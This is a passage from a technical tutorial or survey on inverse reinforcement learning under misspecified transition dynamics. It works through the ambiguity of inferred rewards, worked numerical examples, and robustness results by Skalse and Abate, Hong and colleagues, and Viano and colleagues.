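The wrong rewards lead to wrong decisions only at some slip probabilities. With the true penalty, the short way is worth taking only below a slip probability of 0.083. With ĉ = 11 this threshold falls to 0.042, and with ĉ = 2 it rises to 0.167. A machine chooses wrongly only when the new slip probability lies between its own threshold and the true one, so a test in one or two new places could easily miss the problem.

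The machine with ĉ = 11 loses at most 0.25 per trip, because it only gives up a short way that was slightly better than the detour. Just below its threshold of 0.167, the machine with ĉ = 2 can lose almost 0.5 per trip. Its reward came from a learner that overestimated the danger of slipping. A pessimistic transition model produces a reward that penalizes the pit too little, so the machine takes too many risks when it plans with a more accurate model, even though pessimism may look like the safe choice during inference.

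It also matters which part of the reward the learner gets wrong. When p̂ is 0.1, a reward with the correct pit penalty and a penalty of 0.6 for going the short way fits the expert exactly as well as ĉ = 11 does. On a dry floor, the short way is worth 1 under ĉ = 11 but 0.4 under the second reward, so a machine with the second reward would take the detour even where nobody can slip.

Potential shaping is harmless under any dynamics when the adjustment depends on the state that the agent actually reaches. But a learner that writes its reward as r(s,a) has already averaged the adjustment over the next states in T̂, so the adjustment cancels only under T̂. Skalse and Abate use the term S'-redistribution for a change that preserves this average, and they use such changes to construct the worst cases in the next section.

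The learner in the corridor also knew what the goal was worth. Otherwise, several rewards would have explained the expert's behavior, even with the correct slip probability. For example, a goal worth 1 and a pit worth −5 average −0.2, as do a goal worth 0 and a pit worth −1. The learner can tell these apart by watching the same expert in a second corridor with a different slip probability, as a later section explains.

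### Counting falls instead of choices

The penalties of 11 and 2 come from fitting the expert's choices, as maximum likelihood does. The matching version of MCE IRL instead fits how often the expert ends up in each state, and it gives different penalties when T̂ is wrong.

The expert goes short on 33 per cent of walks and falls into the pit on 20 per cent of those, or 6.6 per cent of all walks. A matching learner adjusts the pit's reward until its own policy falls equally often. With p̂ = 0.1, its policy has to go short on 66 per cent of walks to fall that often, and the pit's reward has to be about +2.8 to make the short way attractive enough. The learner therefore infers that the expert wants to fall in, when the expert strongly wants to avoid it. If p̂ is below 0.066, even a policy that always goes short does not fall often enough, and the algorithm keeps raising the pit's reward without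 limit.

Matching is sometimes more accurate than fitting choices. With p̂ = 0.4, matching gives a penalty of about 4.3, which is closer to the true value than the 2 from fitting choices. But matching is hard to trust because its estimate can have the wrong sign.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), who introduced MCE IRL in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, point out that the learner can avoid this conflict and achieve a match by computing both sides of the comparison with its own transition model. In the corridor, this means multiplying the expert's 33 per cent by p̂ instead of counting real falls. The expert's expected rate of falling becomes 3.3 per cent, and matching gives ĉ = 11, the same as maximum likelihood, though both methods are still wrong about the pit.

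### Reading luck as choice

The matching learner inferred a preference from the expert's unlucky outcomes. An earlier model can also treat chance outcomes as the expert's choices, even when its transition model is correct.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed a model that gives probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. When transitions are deterministic, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so equally good paths are equally likely. The paper compares this model with a Boltzmann-rational one on a small road map with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The path model gives each route a third of the probability, while the Boltzmann-rational model gives the separate route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each because of where the roads divide.

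When outcomes are random, they begin with an exact version. Imagine that chance has settled the result of every possible action in advance. The world is then deterministic, so the path model applies, and the final prediction is an average over all the ways that chance might have settled things. This is usually too expensive to compute. By assuming that randomness in the transitions has only a limited effect on behaviour, they arrive at an approximation in which

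P(path) ∝ exp(total reward) × product of the path's transition probabilities

Consider a choice between a certain 0 and an even gamble on +2 or −2. The approximation gives the following:

| Path | Total reward | Chance of this outcome | Weight | Probability in the path model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the certain 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 21% |
| Gamble and win | 2 | 0.5 | 3.69 | 78% |
| Gamble and lose | −2 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 1% |

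The path model predicts that the expert gambles 79 per cent of the time and wins 98 per cent of those gambles, although the odds are even. The causal model predicts that the expert gambles 50 per cent of the time, because the gamble and the alternative are both worth 0 on average. No policy could achieve the path model's win rate in the real world, because a policy controls whether to gamble but not the result.

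The cause is the order of two operations. Both models work backwards from the end and assign each action a value. For the same reward r and next-state values V, the two calculations are

path model: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ T(s'|s,a) exp V(s')

causal model: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

The path model averages the exponentials and then takes the logarithm, so the best outcomes dominate. Its result is never lower than the plain average, and for small differences in value it exceeds that average by about half the variance of V. With stakes of 0.5 instead of 2, the path model would predict gambling 53 per cent of the time, which is a small error, but with stakes of 5 it would predict 99 per cent.

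*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a version with a temperature τ, r + τ log E[exp(V/τ)], and calls the optimism an artefact of the inference method. As τ approaches zero, the formula depends only on the best outcome with any chance of happening. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) warns that an agent acting on these values might take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward.

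During inference, the bias works in the opposite direction. If an expert gambles half the time, a learner with the path model infers a penalty of about 1.3 for gambling, because without one the model predicts that the expert would gamble more.

In the corridor, the path model fails even with the correct slip probability of 0.2. It predicts that an expert with a pit penalty of 5 takes the short route 57 per cent of the time, instead of 33. Raising the penalty makes almost no difference, because it only reduces the weight of the falling path, which is already close to zero, while the successful path keeps its full weight. No pit penalty can therefore explain the 33 per cent, and the learner has to put a penalty of about 1 on the corridor itself. A learner whose model assumed a dry floor would make much the same mistake.

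The exact version is also wrong here, for a slightly different reason. Its expert behaves as if it knew beforehand whether it would slip. It goes short 62 per cent of the time when it won't slip and almost never when it will, for an average of 50 per cent.

The whole-trajectory entropy that Gleave and Toyer warn against leads to a different error. If the learner keeps the true odds but gives the expert that entropy as a bonus, the gamble's unpredictable result adds log 2 to its value, and the learner predicts that the expert will gamble 67 per cent of the time. The bonus does not depend on the stakes, so a coin flip that changes nothing would also get it. The path-weighting model favours randomness only when the possible outcomes differ in value. Both models credit the expert for chance outcomes that only the environment controls.

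*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the path and causal models coincide when transitions are deterministic. In the original application, Ziebart and colleagues inferred the preferences of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers from more than 100,000 miles of GPS records. They modelled the road network as deterministic, with over 300,000 road segments as states, so the two models coincide there. The path model's most likely routes shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the real ones, against 77.3 per cent for the Boltzmann-rational model. These results provide little evidence of how well the path model would perform when transitions are random.

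### How causal entropy removes the error

In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues traced the problem to information the expert could not have had. Ordinary conditional entropy treats the whole sequence of states as known when it measures the uncertainty of the actions, including states that come later. An agent in a random environment learns its next state only after it has acted, so that state cannot have influenced the action. Causal entropy conditions each action only on the states and actions up to that moment:

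H(A‖S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁,…,Sₜ, A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁)

The learner maximises this quantity while holding the transition probabilities fixed at the values in its model, so it can make the expert's choices more or less random but cannot make good outcomes of those choices more likely. The solution is the causal calculation above, which takes a plain average over next states. This gives 50 per cent in the gamble and 33 per cent in the corridor.

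They also proved that, among all models that match the required averages, the causal one has the smallest worst-case loss when it predicts actions one at a time as the states appear. The proof assumes a known transition model. The 2008 method of averaging over future states has no such guarantee.

Their helicopter experiment is weaker evidence for this correction because it did not test the 2008 path model and the learner had the simulator's dynamics. They made five imperfect demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long, in a simulator with random dynamics. Measured by the true cost, the controller based on causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations, while one based on an earlier method, maximum margin planning, did badly. This shows that the causal entropy method can work with imperfect demonstrations.

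*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* later reached the same correction by a different route, treating planning as inferring which actions a successful agent would have taken. Exact inference also changes the probabilities of chance outcomes, because success is evidence of good luck. Restricting the inference to distributions in which those outcomes follow the true dynamics corrects this and again leads to the soft Bellman equations.

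The name "maximum entropy IRL" can still mean either model. Hong and colleagues, for example, cite the 2008 and 2010 papers together for a single framework but use the causal equations. To tell which model a method uses, a reader has to check whether it averages V or exp V over the next states.

Causal entropy stops the learner from assuming that the expert controls chance outcomes. But it does not correct a wrong T̂, and it still assumes that the expert weighs outcomes by their real probabilities. Skalse and Abate point out that most work on IRL treats people as risk-neutral, though they often are not. Suppose that a cautious expert in the corridor knows that p is 0.2 but plans as if it were 0.4. It takes the short route 13 per cent of the time. A causal learner with the correct slip probability then infers a pit penalty of 11, when the true one is 5. It would infer the same penalty from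 an expert that plans with the true p if it set p̂ to half the true value.

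## Whether a small error in the dynamics means a small error in the reward

A nearly correct transition model guarantees a nearly correct reward in some settings but not in others. By the error formula, the error in an action's inferred reward is at most γ × d_dyn times half the gap between the highest and lowest values of V, so halving the error in the model halves this limit. Hong and colleagues prove a similar bound, but Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee exists, however small the error in the model is. The results are compatible because the two groups let the learner choose from different sets of rewards and measure its mistakes differently.

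### What counts as a guarantee

Skalse and Abate write the learner's behavioural model as a function f from rewards to policies, while the expert actually follows another function, g. When only the dynamics are wrong, f and g are the same kind of planner, but f plans with T̂ and g plans with T. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. If the learner's model explains an expert's behaviour with some reward R̂, so that f(R̂) = g(R), then R̂ is within a distance ε of the expert's true reward R.
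2. If f gives two rewards the same policy, those rewards are within ε of each other.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g are not identical.

The guarantee is that every reward the learner could infer from the behaviour is close to the true reward. The condition about rewards with the same policy means that the learner would also succeed if its model were correct. Without this condition, a learner could meet the guarantee only because the peculiarities of the expert's behaviour happened to avoid the cases that the learner gets wrong. The learner must also never observe behaviour that is impossible under its model, because what it would then infer depends on the details of the algorithm.

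These conditions cover every reward function in the set under consideration. A single bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee.

### Two rewards, one behaviour

The negative result relies on rewards R(s,a,s') that may depend on the outcome s' as well as on the state and action. Two such rewards differ by S'-redistribution under T if they have the same average for every state and action:

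Σ T(s'|s,a) R₁(s,a,s') = Σ T(s'|s,a) R₂(s,a,s')

A planner that uses T works only with these averages, so it chooses the same policy for both rewards. Under a different transition model, the two rewards can have different averages.

Suppose that an agent can press a button or leave it alone. Leaving it alone is worth 0. Pressing it lights a lamp with probability 0.80 and otherwise sounds a buzzer, but the learner believes that the probability of the lamp is 0.79. Consider two rewards:

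| | Lamp | Buzzer | Average of pressing at 0.80 | Average of pressing at 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | −20 | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward B | 20 | −80 | 0 | −1 |

In the real world, an expert with either reward is indifferent between pressing and not pressing, so an MCE expert would press half the time. If the lamp's probability were 0.79, the expert with reward A would press 73 per cent of the time and the expert with reward B 27 per cent.

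Skalse and Abate show that a pair like this exists for any two models that differ. Let u and v be the rewards for the two outcomes, and let p and q be the probabilities that the two models give to the first outcome. The equations

pu + (1−p)v = m

qu + (1−q)v = X

have a solution for every m and X as long as p and q are not equal. The average under one model therefore places no limit at all on the average under the other. Subtracting the equations gives (p − q)(u − v) = m − X, so the two outcomes have to differ more in reward as the models become more alike. To move the average by 1, the outcomes must differ by 100 if the probabilities differ by 0.01, and by 1,000 if they differ by 0.001.

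### The STARC distance

Skalse and Abate compare rewards using a distance called STARC, which depends only on how the rewards rank policies, because comparing their values directly can be misleading. Multiplying a reward by ten can change its values a lot without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative have nearly the same values but rank all policies in opposite orders.

Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other. The STARC distance removes these differences before it compares anything:

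1. Among all the rewards that differ from R by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, take the smallest, meaning the one with the lowest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length, so that the new length is 1. If the length is 0, leave it alone.
3. Treat the other reward in the same way, and take half the straight-line distance between the results.

The distance is 0 for rewards that rank policies identically and 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. A reward that values all policies equally is 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't. By Skalse and Abate's formula, orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart and rewards at an angle of 60 degrees are 0.5 apart, although they describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards.

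If the STARC distance between the true reward and a wrong one is small, switching to a policy that scores higher under the wrong reward can lose only a little true reward, while a large distance means that at least one such switch loses a lot. Both results are specific to one transition model because S'-redistribution depends on the dynamics, so anyone using the distance has to choose which dynamics to compute it under.

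### Why no guarantee below 0.5 exists

Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 5 that if T̂ differs from T at all, the learner's model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds whichever transition model is used to measure the distance. The theorem covers every behavioural model that gives the same policy after an S'-redistribution, including optimal, Boltzmann-rational and MCE experts. Skalse and Abate expect almost any other sensible behavioural model to have this property too, because S'-redistribution changes no policy's expected reward.

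The button example shows why. If we measure distance under the learner's model, in which the lamp's probability is 0.79, rewards A and B are 1 apart, but the expert behaves identically under both in the real world. The learner therefore sees the same behaviour in both cases and returns the same reward, which must be at least 0.5 from A or B. Here it infers that pressing is worth 0 on average, which is exactly 0.5 from each.

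Measuring distance in the expert's world instead requires a different pair of rewards. A reward of 21 for the lamp and −79 for the buzzer averages 0 when the lamp's probability is 0.79 and 1 when it is 0.80. The negative of this reward averages 0 and −1. A learner that assumes 0.79 cannot tell the two rewards apart, so both explain any expert who presses half the time, although the best behaviour in the real world under one is the opposite of the best behaviour under the other.

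These two failures have different remedies. When we measure distance in the expert's world, the learner fails because it has too many explanations to choose from, and a preference for small rewards would steer it away from 21 and −79. When we measure distance under the learner's model, no rule for choosing among explanations can help, because the expert's behaviour contains no information that separates A from B. The second car in the earlier example has this second problem, since its learner needs a reward that works under dynamics other than the expert's.

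The theorem holds even if T̂ is wrong for only one action in one state. In that case, Skalse and Abate assign rewards to that action's outcomes that are large enough to outweigh everything else. One of the two reward functions then favours policies that take the action as often as possible, and the other favours policies that avoid it.

They prove the same result for a wrong discount factor, using potential shaping instead of S'-redistribution. Suppose an agent can go straight to a destination or stop on the way. If we add 90 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract 100 from the reward for continuing, the changes cancel when γ = 0.9, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. When γ = 0.91, they lower the value of stopping by 1, and scaling up both changes can make this loss arbitrarily large.

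The argument is about ambiguity, so it also applies when the learner has made no mistake. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate consider a learner that knows the expert's dynamics exactly but reuses the learned reward under different dynamics. Some of the rewards that explain the expert's behaviour are at the maximum STARC distance from each other under the new dynamics.

### The wrap-around grid

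Skalse and Abate give a less artificial example. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a square grid that wraps around at the edges, so leaving at the top brings it back at the bottom. Under the deterministic dynamics, every move succeeds. Under the slippery dynamics, "right" takes the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other commands slip in the same way.

Rewards depend only on the direction in which the agent actually moves. The following pair has the property that they describe:

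| Actual movement | Reward C | Reward D |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery grid, commanding "right" earns an average of 1 under reward C and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under reward D. Commanding "left" earns an average of −1 under both, and "up" and "down" earn an average of 0 because their slips to the left and right cancel. An MCE expert therefore commands "right" 53 per cent of the time and "left" 7 per cent of the time under either reward.

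On the deterministic grid, the diagonal moves never happen. Reward C still favours going right, but reward D now favours going left. A machine that learned D from an expert on the slippery grid would therefore go left, even if the expert's reward was C and the expert wanted it to go right.

The two sets of dynamics are far apart here, with d_dyn = 4/3. The same construction works for a floor where only 1 per cent of moves slip, which reduces d_dyn to 0.02, but it requires odd rewards. If going straight right is worth −1, going diagonally right has to be worth 199 to keep the average at 1. An expert with this reward walks right because the rare slip outweighs the negative reward it gets on nearly every step.

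### Do the rewards have to depend on outcomes?

Skalse and Abate include the outcome in the reward, though one could object that most IRL algorithms use a reward r(s,a) and never assign values to individual outcomes. In the longer paper, they explain that one can always replace R(s,a,s') with its average r(s,a) without changing any policy's value, but the replacement is valid for only one transition model, and their theorems compare several. Rewarding outcomes also matches what people usually mean by a preference, since someone who presses the button because they want the lamp on does not value pressing for its own sake.

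Using r(s,a) removes S'-redistribution, but potential shaping can cause the same problem, because shaping written into r(s,a) cancels only under T̂. In the button example, if the potentials of the lamp and the buzzer differ by 100, an error of 0.01 in the lamp's probability leaves 1 unit of shaping uncancelled, before discounting. The potentials can be arbitrarily large, so a learner that must allow for every possible r(s,a) still has no guarantee that the error will be small.

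State-only rewards are more promising, but they don't solve the problem on their own. If the lamp and the buzzer are states with rewards of −20 and 80, the original counterexample still works. Only one action leads to these states, so the learner has one equation for two unknown rewards.

Now add a second button, which lights the same lamp with probability 0.30 and otherwise sounds the same buzzer. The learner knows this probability but still believes that the first button's is 0.79 instead of 0.80. Suppose that the lamp is really worth 1 and the buzzer 0. The expert's choices reveal that the buttons are worth 0.8 and 0.3, and the learner solves

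0.79u + 0.21v = 0.8

0.30u + 0.70v = 0.3

The solution is u = 1.014 and v = −0.006, which is nearly right. Whatever the true rewards are, the inferred gap between the lamp and the buzzer is about 2 per cent too large, so STARC distances remain small. For every state-only reward in this environment, a small error in the dynamics means a small error in the reward.

An error in the dynamics distorts the inferred gap more when the two buttons have similar probabilities of lighting the lamp. If the second button lights it with probability 0.78, the same error of 0.01 in the first button's probability makes the inferred gap twice as large as the true one. The learner finds the gap by dividing a difference in value by a difference in probability, and the difference in probability is 0.02 in reality but 0.01 in its model.

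With many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the state often give the learner more equations than unknowns. If T̂ is wrong, there may then be no such reward that fits the expert exactly, which formally violates the condition that the learner can explain every behaviour. This can be useful in practice, because a poor fit is a sign that something in the learner's model is wrong.

Skalse and Abate say that restricting the set of rewards could circumvent Theorem 5, provided that no two rewards in the set coincide under one model and diverge under the other. The set must also contain the expert's true reward, which nobody can check from the behaviour alone.

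### Does every reward have to be safe?

The definition is worst-case, so a strange reward such as 199 for slipping counts as much as an ordinary one. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner could be accurate for most rewards and still fail the definition. As a probabilistic alternative, they suggest choosing a set of rewards that probably contains the true one, such as fairly simple rewards, and showing that the learner is robust on that set.

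In the button equations, changing the transition model can change an action's average reward by at most half of d_dyn times the gap in reward between its best and worst outcomes. If d_dyn is 0.02 and that gap is 2, the average moves by at most 0.02. A small error in the dynamics can therefore reverse an immediate preference between actions only if their average rewards differ by little compared with the gap between their best and worst outcomes.

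In some ordinary decisions, a small change in the dynamics greatly changes the value of an action. Suppose an operation is worth 1 if it goes well and −1,000 if the patient dies. At a death rate of 0.1 per cent, its average value is about 0, and at 0.05 per cent it is about 0.5. The two models differ by only 0.001 in d_dyn, yet the operation goes from barely worth considering to clearly worthwhile. Excluding rewards with very unequal outcomes would therefore exclude rare disasters, which are some of the cases where an accurate reward matters most.

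Prior knowledge can rule out the completely reversed reward. If a surgeon hesitates at a death rate of 0.1 per cent, a reward of +1,000 for a patient's death and −1 for success would explain the hesitation equally well, but an observer can be confident that the surgeon doesn't prefer death to success. Knowing that death is worse still doesn't establish how much worse it is.

### Does the order of all policies matter?

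STARC compares how two rewards rank every policy, including policies that no sensible agent would consider. Suppose that an agent repeatedly chooses one of four options, with the following rewards:

| Option | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |

A machine that maximises the inferred reward correctly picks option 1. The STARC distance is still 0.63, because the inferred and true rewards differ on the other options. That difference would matter if option 1 became unavailable, so a strict distance makes sense for preference elicitation. For imitation it is stricter than necessary, and the next section measures the loss of performance directly.

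The negative result still holds when only the optimal policies are compared. In the longer paper, Skalse and Abate prove that if T̂ and T differ, the learner is not guaranteed to infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. This criterion is strict in another way, since it counts any change in the set of optimal policies as a failure, even when the new optimal policies are almost as good under the true reward.

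A learner can also fail to meet the definition when its dynamics are exactly right. Skalse and Abate consider small changes in the observed policy, such as errors from estimating it with limited data. They prove that if a behavioural model is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy, then an arbitrarily small change in the policy can be consistent with the opposite reward. The Boltzmann-rational and MCE models are both continuous.

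An expert who barely prefers one of two options behaves almost the same as one who barely prefers the other. If one option is worth 0.01 more, an MCE expert chooses it 50.25 per cent of the time, and an observer would need tens of thousands of choices to be confident which option the expert preferred. The two experts' rewards are still at the maximum STARC distance, because STARC distance ignores the strength of preferences.

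Skalse and Abate show that requiring all rewards to have a certain minimum size is not enough to exclude these nearly indifferent experts, because potential shaping can make a reward's numbers large without making its preferences any stronger. The minimum would have to apply to the reward's size after the shaping is removed.

This result affects how much we can conclude from Theorem 5. Ordinary sampling error fails the same kind of test, yet researchers don't usually conclude that learning from samples is hopeless. They accept that weak preferences are harder to detect than strong ones. Unlike sampling error, however, an error in the dynamics does not shrink with more observations of the same behaviour.

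Skalse and Abate also show that, for the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models, an error passes their test exactly when the expert behaves as the learner's model would predict for some reward within a STARC distance of ε from the true one. For an error in the dynamics, that reward is the true one plus γ(T − T̂)V, up to changes that preserve the order of policies. In practice, then, whether the error passes for a particular expert depends on how large this term is compared with the expert's actual preferences.

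### A bound for rewards with a few unknown numbers

Hong and colleagues start from a more limited problem, in which the learner already knows the form of the reward and has to infer only some parameters θ, such as the value of a goal. The learner estimates θ by maximum likelihood under its model of the demonstrator, and its error is the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖².

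They measure the error in the model of the demonstrator by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts samples from another and is 0 when the two are identical. The model may be wrong for any reason, including false beliefs about the dynamics.

Their first theorem, like those of Skalse and Abate, is negative. For any environment with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model, they construct a demonstrator that is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every θ. Each recorded action is this demonstrator's most likely action in that state, yet the learner's squared error is more than half of the largest possible.

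The construction works by adding narrow spikes to the demonstrator's policy. In one example, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring high numbers if θ is near 1 and low numbers if θ is near 0. The dataset is a single choice, the number 1, so the learner reasonably infers that θ is near 1. But if θ is below 0.001, the demonstrator also gives a billion times the normal weight to numbers within a tiny distance of 1, so the true θ could be near 0.

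If the spike is a trillionth wide, the demonstrator picks a number from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the two policies are very similar and the dataset is very unlikely. Hong and colleagues recognise that the construction is adversarial, since it places the spikes exactly where the recorded actions are. It also has little bearing on errors in the dynamics. A small error in the believed dynamics cannot multiply an action's weight by a billion, because it changes each Q-value only slightly, as their later proof shows.

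Their positive result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Take the logarithm of an action's probability and plot it against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. It then has at most one peak, which cannot be too flat. Under this condition, their Theorem 3 gives

expected ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average is over the states that the demonstrator visits, with the reward at its true value. With unlimited data, a short argument gives the same bound. At θ\*, the learner's model predicts the demonstrator's actions worse than a perfect model would, by exactly the KL divergence. The learner's choice θ̃ predicts them at least as well as θ\* does, but no better than a perfect model, so moving from θ\* to θ̃ improves the prediction by at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, moving a distance d from the peak at θ̃ worsens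 the prediction by at least cd²/2. Taking d to be the distance between θ\* and θ̃, cd²/2 cannot exceed the KL divergence, and rearranging gives the theorem.

When data is limited, Hong and colleagues define the true θ as the one a learner with the correct model would infer from the same dataset. Their bound therefore covers only the error from the wrong model, not sampling error.

### How demanding the condition is

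Log-concavity fails when an action is attractive for both low and high values of θ but not for values in between. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid where moving up is the best action if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10. An observer who sees the agent move up cannot tell which range θ is in, and a small change in the model could move the best fit from one range to the other.

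Taken literally, the condition also fails in any state where θ has no effect on the choice. An agent trapped in lava, for example, gains nothing from any action, so it is equally likely to choose each one whatever the goal is worth, and the curve is flat. This does not affect the short argument above, which requires curvature only in the average over visited states.

Even when the condition holds, c can be very small. If an expert chooses between an option worth θ and one worth 0, the curvature is the product of the two choice probabilities. At θ = 2 the product is 0.105, and the factor 2/c is about 19. At θ = 5 the expert takes the better option 99.3 per cent of the time, and the factor rises to about 300. When an expert is this consistent, its choices show which option it prefers but give little information about how much better that option is.

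### From dynamics to behaviour

Corollary 4 connects the bound to the transition model. Let Δ_P be the distance d_dyn between the dynamics that the demonstrator believes in and those that the learner assumes. Hong and colleagues prove that

average KL divergence ≤ 2|A| R_max Δ_P / (1−γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. The proof follows a change in the dynamics through the soft Bellman equations. One step changes a Q-value by at most R_max Δ_P/(1−γ), and the changes accumulate over all later steps, which adds another factor of 1/(1−γ).

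Substituting this into Theorem 3 gives a bound on the squared reward error that is proportional to Δ_P. The bound on the error is then proportional to the square root of Δ_P, so the learner needs a transition model 100 times more accurate to make this bound 10 times smaller.

A tighter bound holds for small errors. If no Q-value changes by more than B, Hoeffding's lemma limits the KL divergence to B²/2. Since B is proportional to Δ_P, the reward error is then at most proportional to Δ_P. If the other conditions hold, halving a small error in the dynamics halves the bound on the reward error.

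The constants are too large for the corollary to give a useful bound in practice. In the gridworlds of Hong and colleagues, there are five actions, the goal is worth at most 4, and γ is 0.98, so the bound on the KL divergence is 100,000 times Δ_P. An error of one percentage point in the chance of slipping gives Δ_P = 0.02 and a bound of 2,000. The squared reward error could not exceed 9 in these experiments, because the learner considered only values between 1 and 4. The bound establishes that the error vanishes as the model improves, but not that the error is small for any realistic model.

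### What the experiments add

The experiments provide better evidence about typical errors. Each of the three gridworlds has 8 × 4 squares and a goal worth 3. The learner was given the rest of the reward and chose the goal's value from 64 candidates. Hong and colleagues calculated the demonstrator's occupancies exactly instead of sampling trajectories, so all the error came from the wrong model of the demonstrator.

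In all three grids, small differences in behaviour went with small errors in the reward, whether the demonstrator underestimated the 30 per cent chance of an unintended move or was too short-sighted. Hong and colleagues describe the relationship as sub-linear.

They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander with a simulated demonstrator who misjudged the engines. The learner had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad from 10,000 observations in each of 10 datasets. In another test, the demonstrator had the right dynamics but had not finished learning the game, and the inferred reward was again more accurate when the behaviour was more similar.

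One test used games collected from 10 people to train a policy that imitated them. This cloned policy acted as the demonstrator. The learner modelled the demonstrator as a mixture of the cloned policy and a nearly optimal one, and the reward error fell as the cloned policy's share increased.

This last result is encouraging because the error did not jump suddenly as the share rose to 100 per cent. The error was bound to be small at 100 per cent, where the learner has the demonstrator's exact policy. The result is limited because the mixtures follow a single path from one policy to the other, and real mistakes about human behaviour may not lie on it. The learner also had only one number to infer in every experiment.

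### How both results can be true

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, although in most real problems many rewards fit equally well. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, which can be small for rewards with opposite preferences and large for rewards with the same preferences. Their third objection is that Hong and colleagues don't establish when strong log-concavity should hold.

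Hong and colleagues concede much of this. They call the assumption of a unique reward "rather strong" and treat ambiguity separately from errors in the model of the demonstrator. They recommend better measures of reward similarity for future work. They also warn that someone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could infer a disastrous reward without knowing it.

The objection to the distance applies less to the experiments than to the theorem. In the gridworlds, the waypoint is always worth 1 and the goal between 1 and 4, so a small change in θ cannot reverse the whole reward or make it zero. The assumption of a unique reward is more important, because it removes the ambiguity that Theorem 5 depends on.

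The single button from earlier is an example. Its lamp lights with probability 0.80, but the learner believes the probability is 0.79. The learner knows that the buzzer is worth 0 and that the lamp is worth some θ between 1 and 4. The true θ is 2, so pressing is worth 1.6 and an MCE expert presses 83.2 per cent of the time. The learner solves 0.79θ = 1.6 and infers θ = 2.025, an error of 0.025, or about 1 per cent. Theorem 3 applies with c = 0.024 and guarantees an error of at most 0.048.

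If the learner can choose any rewards for the lamp and the buzzer, a lamp worth 2.025 and a buzzer worth 0 still explain the expert perfectly. A lamp worth −19.4 and a buzzer worth 80.6 do so equally well, as do a lamp worth 22.6 and a buzzer worth −77.4, because all three pairs predict the same behaviour in the learner's model. If the real probability of the lamp fell to 0.70, pressing would be worth 1.4 with the true reward, about 10.6 with the second pair and about −7.4 with the third.

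The error in the dynamics is 0.01 in both versions of the problem. The results differ because of what the learner already knows about the buzzer, and that knowledge must come from a source other than the expert's choices at this button.

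## How much performance is lost when expert and learner face different dynamics

A learner that only has to imitate an expert needs a policy that earns a high true reward, so errors in the reward it inferred may not matter. Viano and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much true reward this policy loses because the expert acted under different dynamics. The bound is proportional to d_dyn and holds for any state-only reward, but the proof assumes that the learner can reproduce the expert's occupancies exactly, which is sometimes impossible.

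### Copying occupancies from another world

The expert acts in a world with dynamics T^E and the learner in a world with dynamics T^L. The two worlds are otherwise the same, including the reward, which only the expert knows. This is the earlier two-car case, in which the learner has the right model for its own car and drives that car afterwards.

The expert follows an optimal policy under its own dynamics. The learner receives that policy's occupancy measure but not the expert's actions, and uses MCE IRL to match those occupancies under T^L.

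The learner tries to match the expert's state frequencies but not its actions. The joint frequencies of states and actions determine the policy, so matching them would require the learner to use the expert's own policy, which generally leads to different states under different dynamics. Viano and colleagues conclude that matching both is impossible under any mismatch in dynamics. This is slightly too strong, since the expert's policy produces the same joint frequencies in both environments if they differ only in the effects of an action that the expert never takes.

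Their main example has three states. In terms of a pit, an agent stands at the start and can cross to a safe bank or jump into the pit. The bank is worth 1 per step, the pit −1 and the start 0, and the agent stays forever wherever it ends up. In the expert's world, crossing fails with probability ε and the agent falls in. In the learner's world, crossing never fails. The distance d_dyn is therefore 2ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the policies compare as follows:

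| | Expert in its own world | Learner's copy in its world | Best policy in the learner's world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses to cross | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Occupancy of the start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Occupancy of the bank | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Occupancy of the pit | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Value | 7.2 | 7.2 | 9 |

The expert always tries to cross and falls into the pit by accident 10 per cent of the time. The learner can match that rate only by jumping in on purpose, so it jumps 10 per cent of the time. This lowers its value from 9 to 7.2.

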